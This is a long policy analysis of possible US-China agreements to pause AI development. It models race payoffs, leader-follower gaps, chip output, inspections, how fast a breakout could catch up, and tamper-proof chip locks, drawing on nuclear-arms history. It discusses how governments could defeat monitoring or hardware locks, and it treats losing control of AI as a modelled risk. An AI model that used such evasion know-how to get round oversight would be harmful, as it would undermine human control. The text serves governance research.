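Osgood proposed starting with steps small enough that a country could bear the loss if the other side did not reciprocate. In the running example, a country gets 1.0 from a mutual race and 0.6 from holding back alone, a difference of 0.4. If a step covers 5 percent of what is at stake, a country that takes it alone loses 5 percent of that difference, or 0.02. Full mutual restraint would be worth 1.5 more than a race, so the step is worth taking if it has better than about a one in 75 chance of leading there.

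A government can use a small step to find out, at little risk, whether the other will respond at all, but a response is weak evidence of good faith. A bad-faith state gives up 0.7 times the size of a step by matching it, and can gain 2.2 times the size of the next step by cheating on that one. It therefore does better to keep matching as long as the next step is at least a third as large as the current one. If the steps grow, as Osgood recommended, it would match each one until the largest, then cheat.

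Small steps can lead to stable restraint, even with a bad-faith state, if no step is obviously the last and monitoring improves as the steps grow. Opening a data centre to inspection should therefore come before a long halt in training.

The side that pauses first must also be ready to resume. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in 1958, and the Soviet Union started again in September 1961 with a large series it had prepared in advance. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks but needed until April 1962 to begin a new atmospheric series. A government that halts AI training could keep its research teams together and its chips running on other work, so that it could resume training sooner if the other side took advantage of the pause.

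## Agreements between a leader and a follower

The running example gives both countries the same payoffs, as if they were equally strong. The United States actually leads in AI, but China is close enough to hope to catch up. The same limit would therefore affect them differently, and formally equal terms may suit only one of them.

### How large the gap is

Estimates of the gap between the two countries' models depend heavily on the test. In Stanford University's April 2026 AI Index, the best Chinese model was 2.7 percent behind the best American one, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026). In early October the difference was about 3 percent, which China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) called the lowest on record. By December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index from the testing firm Artificial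 Analysis, while the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to 祁's *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (2026).

Much of this sudden change comes from Artificial Analysis revising its index in late October to add real software engineering, scientific research and more unpublished questions. The same Kimi model ranked fourth in the world on the old version and ranks twelfth on the new one. 祁 thinks the new version is fairer because it measures whether a model can work alone on hard problems, and suspects that older tests hid a real difference.

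According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that the gap could reach nine months because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

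The gap in chips is far larger. Epoch AI compares the 2026 output of Nvidia and Huawei, each country's leading chip designer.

| Estimated output in 2026 | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 5.9 million | 1.5 million |
| Computing power, in H100s | 23 million | 880,000 |

Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. American export controls keep the best chipmaking machines out of China, and Huawei is also short of the fast memory that AI chips need. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its output could remain around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

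Chinese companies also use American chips. They had smuggled in the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's computing power, according to the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The true figure could be less than half or more than twice that. Five American companies alone then owned 71 percent of the AI computing power that Epoch AI tracked worldwide.

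Distillation and efficient engineering help explain why China's models are months behind American models even though its chips are years behind. American companies are now trying to stop distillation, which forces Chinese laboratories to rely more on their own data and chips. 祁 also suspects that American laboratories are pulling ahead by using AI to improve AI. If so, the gap may keep growing while the two governments talk.

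### A freeze or an equal ceiling

If the two governments agreed that neither country would train anything stronger than its own best existing model, the United States would keep its lead for as long as the freeze lasted. If they instead set one ceiling for both countries, somewhat above the best American model, American companies would reach it first and stop, and Chinese companies would catch up some months later. Washington would prefer the freeze and Beijing the ceiling, so each would have a reason to hold out for the deal it favored, even if both preferred either deal to a race.

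Under an equal ceiling on training, the United States would still have an advantage because it could run many more copies of its models. A freeze would not fully preserve the American lead, because Chinese companies could keep improving the software around their existing models.

Beijing has some reason to suspect that American proposals for restraint are meant to hold China back. In September 2022, weeks before Washington imposed sweeping chip controls, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 Cairo Review essay by a critic of American policy, argues that the controls aim to slow China and have blocked progress on international safety rules, which cannot work without Chinese participation. Dario Amodei probably added to the suspicion by combining his appeals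 for restraint with calls for tighter chip controls.

When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, President Trump called it a "wake-up call", and many commentators concluded that the United States had to race harder to keep its lead. Goldstein and Salib (2025) draw the opposite conclusion in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner with only half a mile left might sensibly run if the opponent is still at the starting line, but two runners who are both at the starting line should call the race off.

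This argument would appeal less to an American government that believes it has regained a large lead. It also leaves open whether two equal rivals could trust each other to stop.

### A model with unequal players

Roussel and colleagues include the gap in their model of a race to superintelligence. Each country either races or pauses to make its work as safe as possible. The pause is temporary, so one country still wins. Winning safely is worth 1, and if the winner takes everything, losing safely is worth 0. Losing control of AI is worth −L to both countries, so when L is 1, losing safely is halfway in value between winning safely and losing control.

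The chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if the eventual winner raced and zero if it paused. When both countries race or both pause, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−gap/uncertainty)), where uncertainty reflects how little anyone knows about what superintelligence requires. With the gap and uncertainty both at 0.2, the leader wins 73 percent of the time. If only the follower races, its chance of winning rises from 27 to 44 percent.

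The table gives the leader's payoff first.

| | L = 1 | L = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.73, 0.27 |
| Leader pauses, follower races | 0.50, 0.31 | 0.43, 0.24 |
| Leader races, follower pauses | 0.60, 0.02 | 0.47, −0.11 |
| Both race | 0.47, 0.08 | 0.32, −0.07 |

When L is 1, the leader does better by pausing no matter what the follower does, because it has a good chance of winning anyway and would rather not add to the danger. The follower does better by racing because it needs the extra speed. When L is 2, the follower does better by matching the leader's pause (0.27, against 0.24 for racing), so both pause.

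With these inputs, the leader pauses at any L if the follower also pauses, and pauses even if the follower races once L is above about 0.70. The follower pauses if the leader does only when L is above about 1.57, and would pause while the leader races only when L is above about 3.63.

The model has four possible outcomes. In "preemption" both countries race, and in "safe harmony" both pause. In "subversion" the leader pauses and the follower races. "Trust" is a coordination game. The size of the gap between the leader and the follower affects which outcome occurs.

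| L | Two equal countries | Gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Preemption | Preemption |
| 1 | Trust | Subversion |
| 2 | Trust | Safe harmony |
| 3 | Safe harmony | Safe harmony |

Goldstein and Salib are therefore partly right. When L is 1, two countries could both pause only if they are equal. When L is 2, unequal countries pause without needing to trust each other, but equal ones might still race out of fear.

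Greater confidence about how to build superintelligence makes restraint harder. If uncertainty falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the follower matches a pause only when L is above about 3.6. Progress in AI could therefore weaken the case for a pause by reducing this uncertainty, unless it also made governments more afraid.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that countries in their model choose only once. Neither country can punish a breach, learn from the other's conduct or change course as the gap between them changes. The loser also never builds its own superintelligence. Only the winner's choice affects the danger, so a follower with almost no chance of winning adds almost no danger by racing. That would be false if the follower could lose control of a system before the leader finished. The model is useful mainly for showing that fear of catastrophe may persuade the leader well before it persuades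 the follower.

### When one side expects to grow stronger

When the two sides make a series of choices, the gap between leader and follower can itself undermine an agreement. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explains why. A state that expects to be stronger later may sincerely promise to keep today's terms, but once it is stronger it can demand better ones. Its rival foresees this and may prefer to fight while it still has the advantage. Powell was writing about war, but the same reasoning applies to a leader deciding whether to race.

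In the running example, mutual restraint is worth 5.0 per period to the two countries together, and a race is worth 2.0. Suppose the United States, which is ahead, would get 1.4 of that 2.0 if the race began today, but only 0.8 if it began after China had gained ground under an equal ceiling. With a δ of 0.9, racing now is worth 14 to the United States. If it accepts the ceiling instead, China can later insist on a new division that leaves the United States with little more than 0.8 per period. From the second period on, that is worth about 7.2 today. Even if China gave up the entire 5.0 in the first period to win agreement, the United States would get only about 12.2. It would therefore race, even though restraint is worth 50 to the two countries together and a race is worth 20.

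This is a pessimistic case. A race would hurt China too, so Washington could refuse the new terms and might succeed. Both governments would keep an even split if each believed the other would respond to any new demand by racing. But a government that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage could hardly rely on that outcome.

A freeze creates the same problem for Beijing. If American laboratories kept improving their algorithms while large training runs stopped, the United States would be better placed to win a race when the freeze ended. Its promise not to use that advantage would be no more credible than China's would be under an equal ceiling.

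### Ratios and gradual ceilings

One way to reduce the problem is to fix the two sides' relative strength. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did this for battleships by limiting the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons each and Japan to 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3.

Japan had wanted 70 percent of the American total but accepted 60. American codebreakers had read its diplomatic messages and knew that it would accept less than 70. In return for Japan accepting the lower figure, the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific, which made the smaller Japanese fleet safer in its own waters. Japan's chief delegate, Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, also understood that without a treaty the United States could outbuild Japan by much more than five to three.

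Many Japanese officers still saw the ratio as a humiliation. Japan announced in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of naval talks in London after the other powers refused to grant it parity. The treaty's limits expired at the end of that year. The ratio had lasted more than a decade, but it depended on Japanese leaders who thought a naval arms race would be worse, and those leaders lost influence.

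A ratio would suit computing power better than models, because inspectors can count chips. Choosing the numbers would be difficult. Huawei's output this year is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, so a 5:3 ratio would be a huge gain for China, and Washington would almost certainly refuse it. A ratio based on present strength would be much more lopsided than the one Japan resented.

The governments could instead let China's share rise in stages. In the earlier example, the American payoff from a race fell from 1.4 to 0.8 in one step. Washington would have needed 6.8 in the first period to accept that, which is more than the 5.0 available. If the fall came in two steps of 0.3, Washington would need 4.1 in the first period and 3.8 in the second. China could provide both amounts, perhaps through trade concessions, and still do better than in a race. Each stage could also depend on successful inspections,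 so a breach would stop the next increase.

Gradual ceilings work only if the two sides can control the pace. A discovery that let China catch up suddenly, or let the United States pull too far ahead to be caught, would bring back the original problem.

### Paying the follower with knowledge

The leader could also make second place more attractive. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, with a gap of 0.2 and an L of 1, the follower would match a pause if losing were worth at least 22 percent as much as winning. But a promise to share the benefits after winning has the problem Powell describes, because a winner with overwhelming power could ignore it, so the follower would want its share before the leader wins.

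The draft paper *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines a deal in which the follower stops pursuing the most powerful technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it passes on an older one, so the follower keeps advancing but the gap stays the same. If either side cheats, both race. Under the deal, the leader is sure to finish first, the follower saves the cost of research, and both face fewer accidents because only the leader tests new systems.

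When the prize is large, such a deal can require a gap that is neither too small nor too large. A follower that is very close would rather try to overtake the leader, and a leader that is very far ahead has little reason to offer concessions. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the deal works only when the follower is exactly two discoveries behind.

Paying the follower in money can be less reliable than sharing knowledge, because the leader would keep moving ahead and could stop paying once the follower was no longer a threat. The follower would expect this and start racing while it still posed a threat, so the deal might never begin. Sharing knowledge keeps the follower close enough to restart the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to honour the deal. Stafford and Trager find that this arrangement can sometimes work even when one side cannot observe whether the other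 is complying.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a historical example of an agreement between leaders and followers. Countries without nuclear weapons objected to a first draft that only barred them from acquiring any, and the final text promised them help with civilian nuclear technology. However, some studies have found that countries that received such help were more likely to pursue weapons. The same could happen in AI, where a method for building a better medical model may also help build a dangerous one.

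China is also poorly suited to the follower's role. It would have to let the United States develop the most powerful AI first and hope to remain safe afterward. Unlike China, most countries that gave up nuclear weapons were not competing with the United States for world leadership, and several had American protection.

Goldstein and Salib's proposal requires less of China and more of the United States. They propose a joint laboratory, run by an American and a Chinese chief executive, that would give both countries the most advanced systems at the same time. Neither side would then fear that the other was about to leap ahead, as long as both were confident that no secret laboratory was ahead of the joint one. But the United States would give up its lead at the start, in exchange for restraint by China that the United States would have to keep checking.

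### Trading chips for limits

Washington could ease its chip controls in return for a Chinese limit on training. This would address the Chinese complaint directly and offer something that China cannot soon produce. It would also weaken the American position if the agreement later failed. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, if the United States exported three million H200s (an improved version of the H100) in 2026, China's factories could not match that computing power before 2028 or 2029. Since the H200 calculates at about the same speed as the H100, those exports would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's estimated output for the year.

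China could stop complying at any time, but the United States could not take back chips it had already delivered. To limit that risk, the United States could deliver chips in small batches, each after a successful inspection, or rent China computing power in data centres outside the country and cut off access after a breach. Beijing would probably accept rented capacity only as a supplement to its own chips, because it has been trying to end its dependence on American suppliers.

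### Pausing from behind

All of these remedies assume that the follower needs some inducement. *Pause from behind*, an online essay, argues that a follower with no chance of winning should pause even without one. If the leader will win anyway, and winning means control over the world, the follower can affect only whether humanity survives the leader's victory. Its pause might persuade the leader to slow down and take more care. Even a small chance of that is worthwhile if the follower prefers living under the leader to human extinction.

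The leader should then pause too if it would notice the follower restarting and could itself restart in time to win. According to the essay, these conditions are strict. A new discovery during the pause could let the follower jump ahead. A leader that raced harder to make its rival's position hopeless would increase the danger.

More formal work gives the idea some support. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Trager and colleagues (2024) note that a state may give up the race if it learns it is far behind, which lowers the risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of rival states with risky technologies, finds that a follower with limited capabilities holds back from using such a technology unless it catches up with the leader.

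A follower that still has a chance might also gain from pausing first. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, with an L of 0.5 and a gap of 0.2, both countries race and the follower gets 0.15. If it could pause visibly before the leader chose, the leader would pause too, and the follower would get 0.27. But the follower could then get 0.34 by secretly starting again, so its pause would reassure the leader only if inspectors could confirm it.

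China still has some chance of catching up with the United States, and its leaders may doubt that the first country to build superintelligence would control the world. Both points weaken the argument that China should pause while it is behind. A Chinese pause would remove the reason Scott Bessent gave for refusing an American one, but the United States could still use the time to extend its lead.

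## How much time each side has to answer a breakout

Both countries would keep most of what they need to start again, whichever paused first. A pause is therefore safe only while each side could detect a breakout and respond before the other gained a decisive advantage. Nuclear strategists faced the same problem when they considered what would happen after complete disarmament.

### The race to rebuild

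Disarmament can destroy weapons but not the knowledge of how to make them. Schelling first wrote about deterrence under total disarmament in 1962 and returned to the subject in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009). He thought the useful question about a disarmed country was how many weapons it could build and how soon. Switzerland, he suggested, did not really have an army, for example, but could have one within a day of deciding to.

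After nuclear disarmament, a government could still hide enough plutonium for a bomb in a kitchen freezer, so each would have to assume that the others had kept some. In a serious crisis, all of them would hurry to rebuild their weapons. The first to finish could attack its rivals' laboratories, or threaten to, while it kept building. Every former nuclear power would therefore keep plans to rearm at short notice and a list of targets to strike first. Schelling called this "a nervous world" and preferred one with a small number of nuclear weapons.

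The danger of a breakout depends on how long rebuilding takes compared with how long the other side takes to notice. Suppose two countries can rebuild weapons equally fast and each would notice the other's effort after a month, so whoever starts first finishes a month ahead. If rebuilding takes a year, the second country is 11 months into its own effort when the first finishes, and may be hard to coerce. If rebuilding takes two weeks, the first country has weapons before the second notices.

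The capacity to rebuild could also prevent the race. Ford (2010), in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, traces this idea to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946, an American plan for international control of atomic energy. Its drafters knew that no international body could stop a government from seizing the nuclear plants on its territory. They proposed spreading the plants among the major powers, so that if one country seized its plants, the others could do the same and nobody would gain. The writer Jonathan Schell revived the argument in 1984 with a plan for abolishing nuclear weapons in which "factory would deter factory".

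Critics replied that countries that stayed ready to rearm would preserve the institutions that wanted the weapons. Ford does not settle whether the idea could work if countries had no weapons at all, but notes that the United States already relied on it for smaller cuts. Washington felt able to deploy fewer warheads because it kept others in storage and could make more.

Schelling accepted that a country might deter others from rearming by promising to rearm promptly if they did. Schell's argument works only if a short head start is worth little. In *Freezer Burn, Part II* (2009), Bollfrass thought Schelling had overrated what a country could achieve with a handful of rebuilt weapons. In a 2012 Brookings paper, Michael O'Hanlon argued that an abolition treaty would need clear rules for when major powers could rearm after a violation. Such rules would at least help a country answering a breach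 avoid looking like the one that started it.

### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958 while they negotiated a ban. They did this without a treaty or inspectors. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, but it did not.

On the evening of 30 August 1961, Moscow announced that it would resume nuclear testing. American intelligence had learned of this shortly before, and the White House responded within about two hours, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The first Soviet explosion followed on 1 September, and the United States set off a small underground device in Nevada two weeks later. By then Washington had announced ten Soviet tests, three of them in the megaton range, and it complained that Moscow had acted "without warning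 but after a great deal of preparation", in a statement reproduced by the American Presidency Project. On 30 October the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever tested.

The Soviet head start came almost entirely from this preparation, which the moratorium did not forbid. Other countries could detect a large explosion in the atmosphere almost at once, so better monitoring of tests would have made little difference. The United States still needed nearly eight months to begin its own atmospheric tests. Kennedy said in March 1962 that a country could not keep its best scientists and laboratories on standby indefinitely in case someone else broke an agreement. When the Senate considered the test ban treaty the next year, the Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support conditional on keeping the ability to resume atmospheric tests quickly.

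Each side's guesses about the other also weakened the moratorium. According to the State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61*, American analysts judged on 7 September that Soviet commanders had been pressing for tests, and that in the spring Moscow had probably expected the United States to resume testing first and take the blame.

Its collapse did limited military harm. A few months of testing could not make either country safe from the other's existing weapons, so the United States had time to recover. A breakout in AI might leave the other side less time to do so.

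### What a pause in AI leaves in place

A country that paused AI development would still have its models, researchers and chips. The chips would keep serving customers, so the country would not need to rebuild anything before using them to break the pause. The preparation that took the Soviet Union months might be invisible in AI, because a data centre that runs models for customers already has most of what it needs to train one.

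The most detailed plan for a pause is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The group, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, offers it as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030. AI advances more slowly until it matches the best human experts in 2035. The two countries then pause AI development until 2040.

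Under the pause Gan summarises, each side would declare its computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Training would take place only in audited facilities, and researchers would work openly, so that each side could see what the other had discovered.

Plan A is meant to slow the discovery of better algorithms while letting the number of data centres grow. In the online discussion of the plan, one contributor to the project preferred to restrict the supply of chips heavily and let algorithms improve, and thought this could often gain 15 to 30 years. Another participant doubted that any deal could survive the discovery of a very efficient algorithm for superintelligence, because both governments could probably hide enough computing power to run it and neither would know whether the other had.

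Semafor compared the plan to a fairy tale in which leaders put aside politics and greed. Its doubt about whether governments would sign the plan is fair. Gan asks whether they would still want to keep such an agreement several years later.

### How long a follower needs to catch up

If both countries pause while China is six months behind, and China then secretly resumes, it needs 12 months to catch up in Gan's model, twice the original gap. A follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, and the gain from learning shrinks as the follower has less left to copy.

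In a simplified version, the follower makes one month's worth of progress each month before the pause, with 0.2 coming from its own research and 0.8 from learning the leader's ideas. That learning closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month.

| Months after the follower resumes | Remaining gap, in months of progress | Follower's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
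| 9 | 0.8 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 |

The follower catches up in ln(1 + kG/a)/k months, where a is the speed of its own research, G is the initial gap and k is the share of the gap that learning closes each month. Here k is 0.133 and the catch-up time is 12 months.

The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project, not measurements. Gan calculated that, for both to be true, 81 percent of the follower's initial progress must come from learning from the leader. The lag is close to the seven-month average that Epoch AI estimates for Chinese models, but nobody has tested the catch-up time, because no leader has ever stopped.

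### The price of deterring a secret advance

The leader has those 12 months to respond. If inspectors find the breakout in that time, the leader restarts and both countries get R. If they don't, the follower gets T. The leader's threat to restart is believable with these payoffs.

Gan measures monitoring by its intensity, m, the average number of findings per month that it would produce while a breakout was under way. The chance of discovering a breakout within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). A state does at least as well by complying if

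e^(−mw)T + (1 − e^(−mw))R ≤ M,

which means that

m ≥ ln((T − R)/(M − R))/w.

In the running example, the logarithm is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. A 12-month window requires an m of 0.032, and at that value inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a breakout.

Both governments must also be willing to pay for the monitoring. Gan assumes that each unit of monitoring intensity, m, costs each country 27, so an m of 0.032 costs 0.86. Neither country will spend more than M − R, the 1.5 it gains when both hold back, which limits m to 0.056. At that intensity, monitoring deters a breakout only if the window is at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would cost each country more than it gains from the agreement.

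Deterrence at the lowest sufficient intensity requires only a 32 percent chance of discovery, which equals the minimum discount factor for grim trigger. Under grim trigger, a cheater gets T now and R in every later period, so its average payoff weights T by 1 − δ and R by δ. In Gan's game, the weight on R is the chance of discovery instead of δ. In both cases, cheating stops being worthwhile once the weight on R reaches (T − M)/(T − R), which is 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent.

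A 32 percent chance of discovery may be enough to deter a government that reasons as it does in the model, but it offers little protection against one that cheats anyway, because the breakout would succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing that to 10 percent would require an m of 0.19, which would cost each country 5.2, over three times what it gains from the agreement. Both would agree to that standard only if monitoring cost less than a third as much.

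### Why the window shrinks

Neither side's models improve during the pause, but both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. After two years, a follower would have 16 times as much computing power and could do its own research four times as fast, so it would need much less time to catch up.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | M after paying for it |
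|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Racing has a value of 1.0. The time each side has to answer a breakout falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that both countries would rather race than keep to the agreement. An outside observer would still see the same gap between their AI models as on the first day.

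The date moves a long way when Gan changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Window needed (months) | Last month the agreement can hold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 | Never holds |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 7.9 | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 8.9 | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 6.9 | 10.9 |
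| Both countries do the same safety research | 5.4 | 25.5 |

Gan's game covers the period up to month 31.8. The proposed pause lasts 36 months, so a breakout begun after month 31.8 could not succeed before the scheduled restart.

The last row describes an agreement that commits the follower to as much safety research as the leader and has inspectors check this too. In Gan's simulations, this cuts the risk of catastrophe under a 36-month pause by about a third. Applying the same cut to the running example lowers the risk under mutual restraint from 10 to 6.8 percent and raises M from 2.5 to 2.6, which makes the agreement worth more to both countries and cheating less tempting. The benefit disappears if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27 percent.

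Plan A's pause would last 60 months. In Gan's equations, a follower that broke out near the end of such a pause would catch up in about a month. Even if monitoring cost half as much and both countries did the same safety research, the agreement would run out at about month 42. (Gan's example starts its pause at an earlier stage of AI than Plan A does, so this is only a rough guide.)

### Why near-equals have less time

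The follower in the main example does about as much research of its own as it could with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. Gan also considers followers that are still six months behind but have more compute and depend less on copying. The first column of the table converts their research speeds into shares of the leader's compute.

| Follower's compute, compared with the leader's | Progress from learning | Window at the start (months) | Last month the agreement can hold |
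|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 81% | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 7% | 61% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 18% | 41% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 0% | 6.0 | Never holds |
| 100% | 0% | 4.4 | Never holds |

China is probably closer to the second row than the first, judging by the chips Huawei makes and the American chips Chinese companies already use. If so, the agreement would last about eight months at Gan's monitoring cost. Halving that cost would cut the window needed to about 3.4 months, so even a follower with as much compute as the leader could start an agreement.

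If the two countries also have equally good models, a cheater moves ahead on the first day. According to Gan, how long an agreement can last then depends on how long a lead must be to decide the outcome. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, no agreement can hold. If it takes 12 months, an agreement can last until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8.

This seems to contradict Schell, who expected everyone to be safe if all had equal capacity to rebuild. But Schell's countries could restore the balance even after another had moved first, while a country in Gan's example cannot recover if it finds the breakout too late.

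### Whether a short lead would be decisive

That assumption is the most doubtful. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and is still first to reach AI that surpasses human experts in every field, at month 39.6. The follower loses because it has run out of ideas to copy and its own research is only 13 percent as fast as the leader's. Its breakout is decisive only if it can use its temporary lead, for example to sabotage the leader's data centres before the leader catches up.

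Bollfrass's objection to Schelling applies here too. If Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence, a lead of a few months might bring commercial and intelligence advantages but not control. T would then be much lower. If it fell to 2.2, as in the coordination game, a state that expected the other to comply could be deterred without monitoring. If T rose from 3.2 to 4.0, the agreement would need a window of 12.5 months and could not hold even on the first day.

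The monitoring cost is an assumption, like the values of survival and control. Halving it makes the agreement last for most of a three-year pause, while doubling it keeps the agreement from ever beginning. The date of 18.9 months is therefore an illustration. The claim that the window shrinks as compute grows is much more robust, since it holds in every version Gan tries that has a window at all.

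The danger of a race affects both when an agreement can start to hold and how long it lasts. In Gan's high-risk scenario, the leader's threat becomes believable only after about six months, and monitoring becomes too expensive after month 10.4, so the agreement can hold only between those points. If a race carries a 28 percent risk, the threat is believable from the start, but the agreement is worth so little that it lasts only a few days.

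Gan also assumes a fixed window of 12 months for China to discover a breakout by the United States, the leader. But American compute would grow during a pause too. If 12 months of full-speed progress were enough for a decisive American lead, China's window would shrink faster than the United States' window, and the agreement would end at month 12.4 because China could no longer rely on it.

The model assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm or reveal secrets, which makes the agreement look too durable. It also makes the agreement look too fragile by limiting the governments to one round, so they cannot reward each other for years of compliance.

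### Slowing the clock

Growing compute shrinks the window, so the most direct remedy is to stop adding chips. If both countries stopped when the pause began, the window would stay at about 15 months under Gan's equations. The agreement in the main example could then last indefinitely, as long as nothing else changed.

A cap on chips without limits on research would only slow the decline in the time each side has to answer a breakout, because algorithms would keep improving. Plan A has the opposite weakness, because it restrains algorithms but lets compute grow. A pause meant to last five years would probably need to limit both. That would be expensive, since companies want more chips to serve customers with existing models.

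At the start, taking away 44 percent of the follower's compute would slow its own research by a quarter but lengthen its catch-up time only from 12 to 13.5 months. Halving the rate at which it learns from the leader would lengthen that time to 14.9 months. Tighter security at American laboratories might therefore delay China more than taking away its chips would, though Plan A's open research would work against this.

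Faster detection helps, but the deadline for detecting a breakout has to get shorter as the pause goes on. A rule that inspectors find any breakout within a year is adequate on the first day. By month 12, a follower could catch up in 8.6 months, so inspectors who took ten months would satisfy the rule and still be too late.

A faster response helps almost as much. In the main example, each month that the leader needs to restart shortens the agreement's life by about four months. The leader could stay ready to restart, as the Joint Chiefs wanted to do with nuclear tests. But that readiness would also help the leader break out, so Beijing would have reason to see it as a threat. Equal, openly declared readiness on both sides would be easier to accept than a secret advantage.

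The two governments could also agree on shorter pauses. A follower that cheated from the first day of a 12-month pause would only catch up as it ended, so a breakout could not put it ahead before then. If the governments renewed the pause without first training anything new, the next one could safely last 8.6 months, and the one after that about 6.5 months. The cheater would still erase most of the leader's advantage before each restart. A fixed end date also brings back the problem of a known last round.

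Short pauses also leave less time for safety research. In Gan's simulations, a 12-month mutual pause lowers the risk of catastrophe from 80 to 27 percent, and a 24-month pause lowers it to 7 percent. These figures assume that the first country to finish can remove the danger from the other's project. If it cannot, the risk after a 24-month pause is still 79 percent, largely because the other country does less safety research and eventually finishes its own system.

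### Chips that refuse forbidden work

All these remedies leave each country with chips that it could immediately use for a forbidden training run. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", describe AI chips that could prevent this. Each chip would carry an extra processor inside a casing that disables the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could prove to the other side what work the chip had done, or it could block work that broke the rules, such as training a model above a certain size that had not passed safety tests.

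Neither country could change the rules alone, because an update would need digital signatures from all the major states in the agreement. Each version would expire after a few months so that nobody could keep using an old one. To break out, a government would have to defeat the locks or make new chips without them. Either would take time, which would give the other side longer to respond.

The locks would also restrict the victim of a breach. Suppose Beijing discovered a software flaw that unlocked all its chips at once. It could race with its full computing power while American chips were still locked out of large training runs. Washington would have to unlock its own chips before it could respond, so a design meant to give it more time would slow its restart. Beijing could also refuse to sign the next update, and American chips would then shut down when the current rules expired.

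Aarne and Petrie suggest that a smaller group of signatories could extend the existing rules if the full group disagreed. This is awkward with only two countries. If both must sign an extension, either can shut down the other's chips by refusing. If one signature is enough, a country could agree to stricter rules and secretly keep some of its chips running under the old rules.

In a simple model comparing locks with inspections, mutual restraint is worth 1 to each side, winning a race is worth 1.5, and losing or a catastrophe is worth 0. If a race carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, cheating is worthwhile only if a state's chance of winning is above 74 percent. With inspections alone, the other side can respond as soon as it discovers the breach, which keeps the cheater's chance fairly close to 50 percent. A flaw in the locks that freed only one side's chips could raise that side's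 chance well above 74 percent.

Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one based on locks. The weakness of a verification agreement is that both countries would keep large amounts of unrestricted compute, and if the agreement collapsed, they could use all of it for dangerous work at the same time. Locks would be better only if a breakout could succeed before the other side could respond. In 2025 Aarne and Petrie doubted this was plausible, because under nearly continuous verification the decisive step might have to be finished within hours.

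Both versions depend on chips that each government trusts. The United States and China could each supply one of two processors and have the chip shut down if the processors' outputs differed. Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of chips. If someone had altered 1,000 chips and inspectors tested one chip in a thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of testing at least one altered chip.

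Older chips would have no such processor. If compute doubled every six months and every new chip carried one, the older chips would make up about 6 percent of the total after two years. But that 6 percent would be all the computing power that existed when the agreement began. It was enough to train the models that led the two governments to seek a pause, so the governments would have to monitor the older chips in some other way or destroy them.
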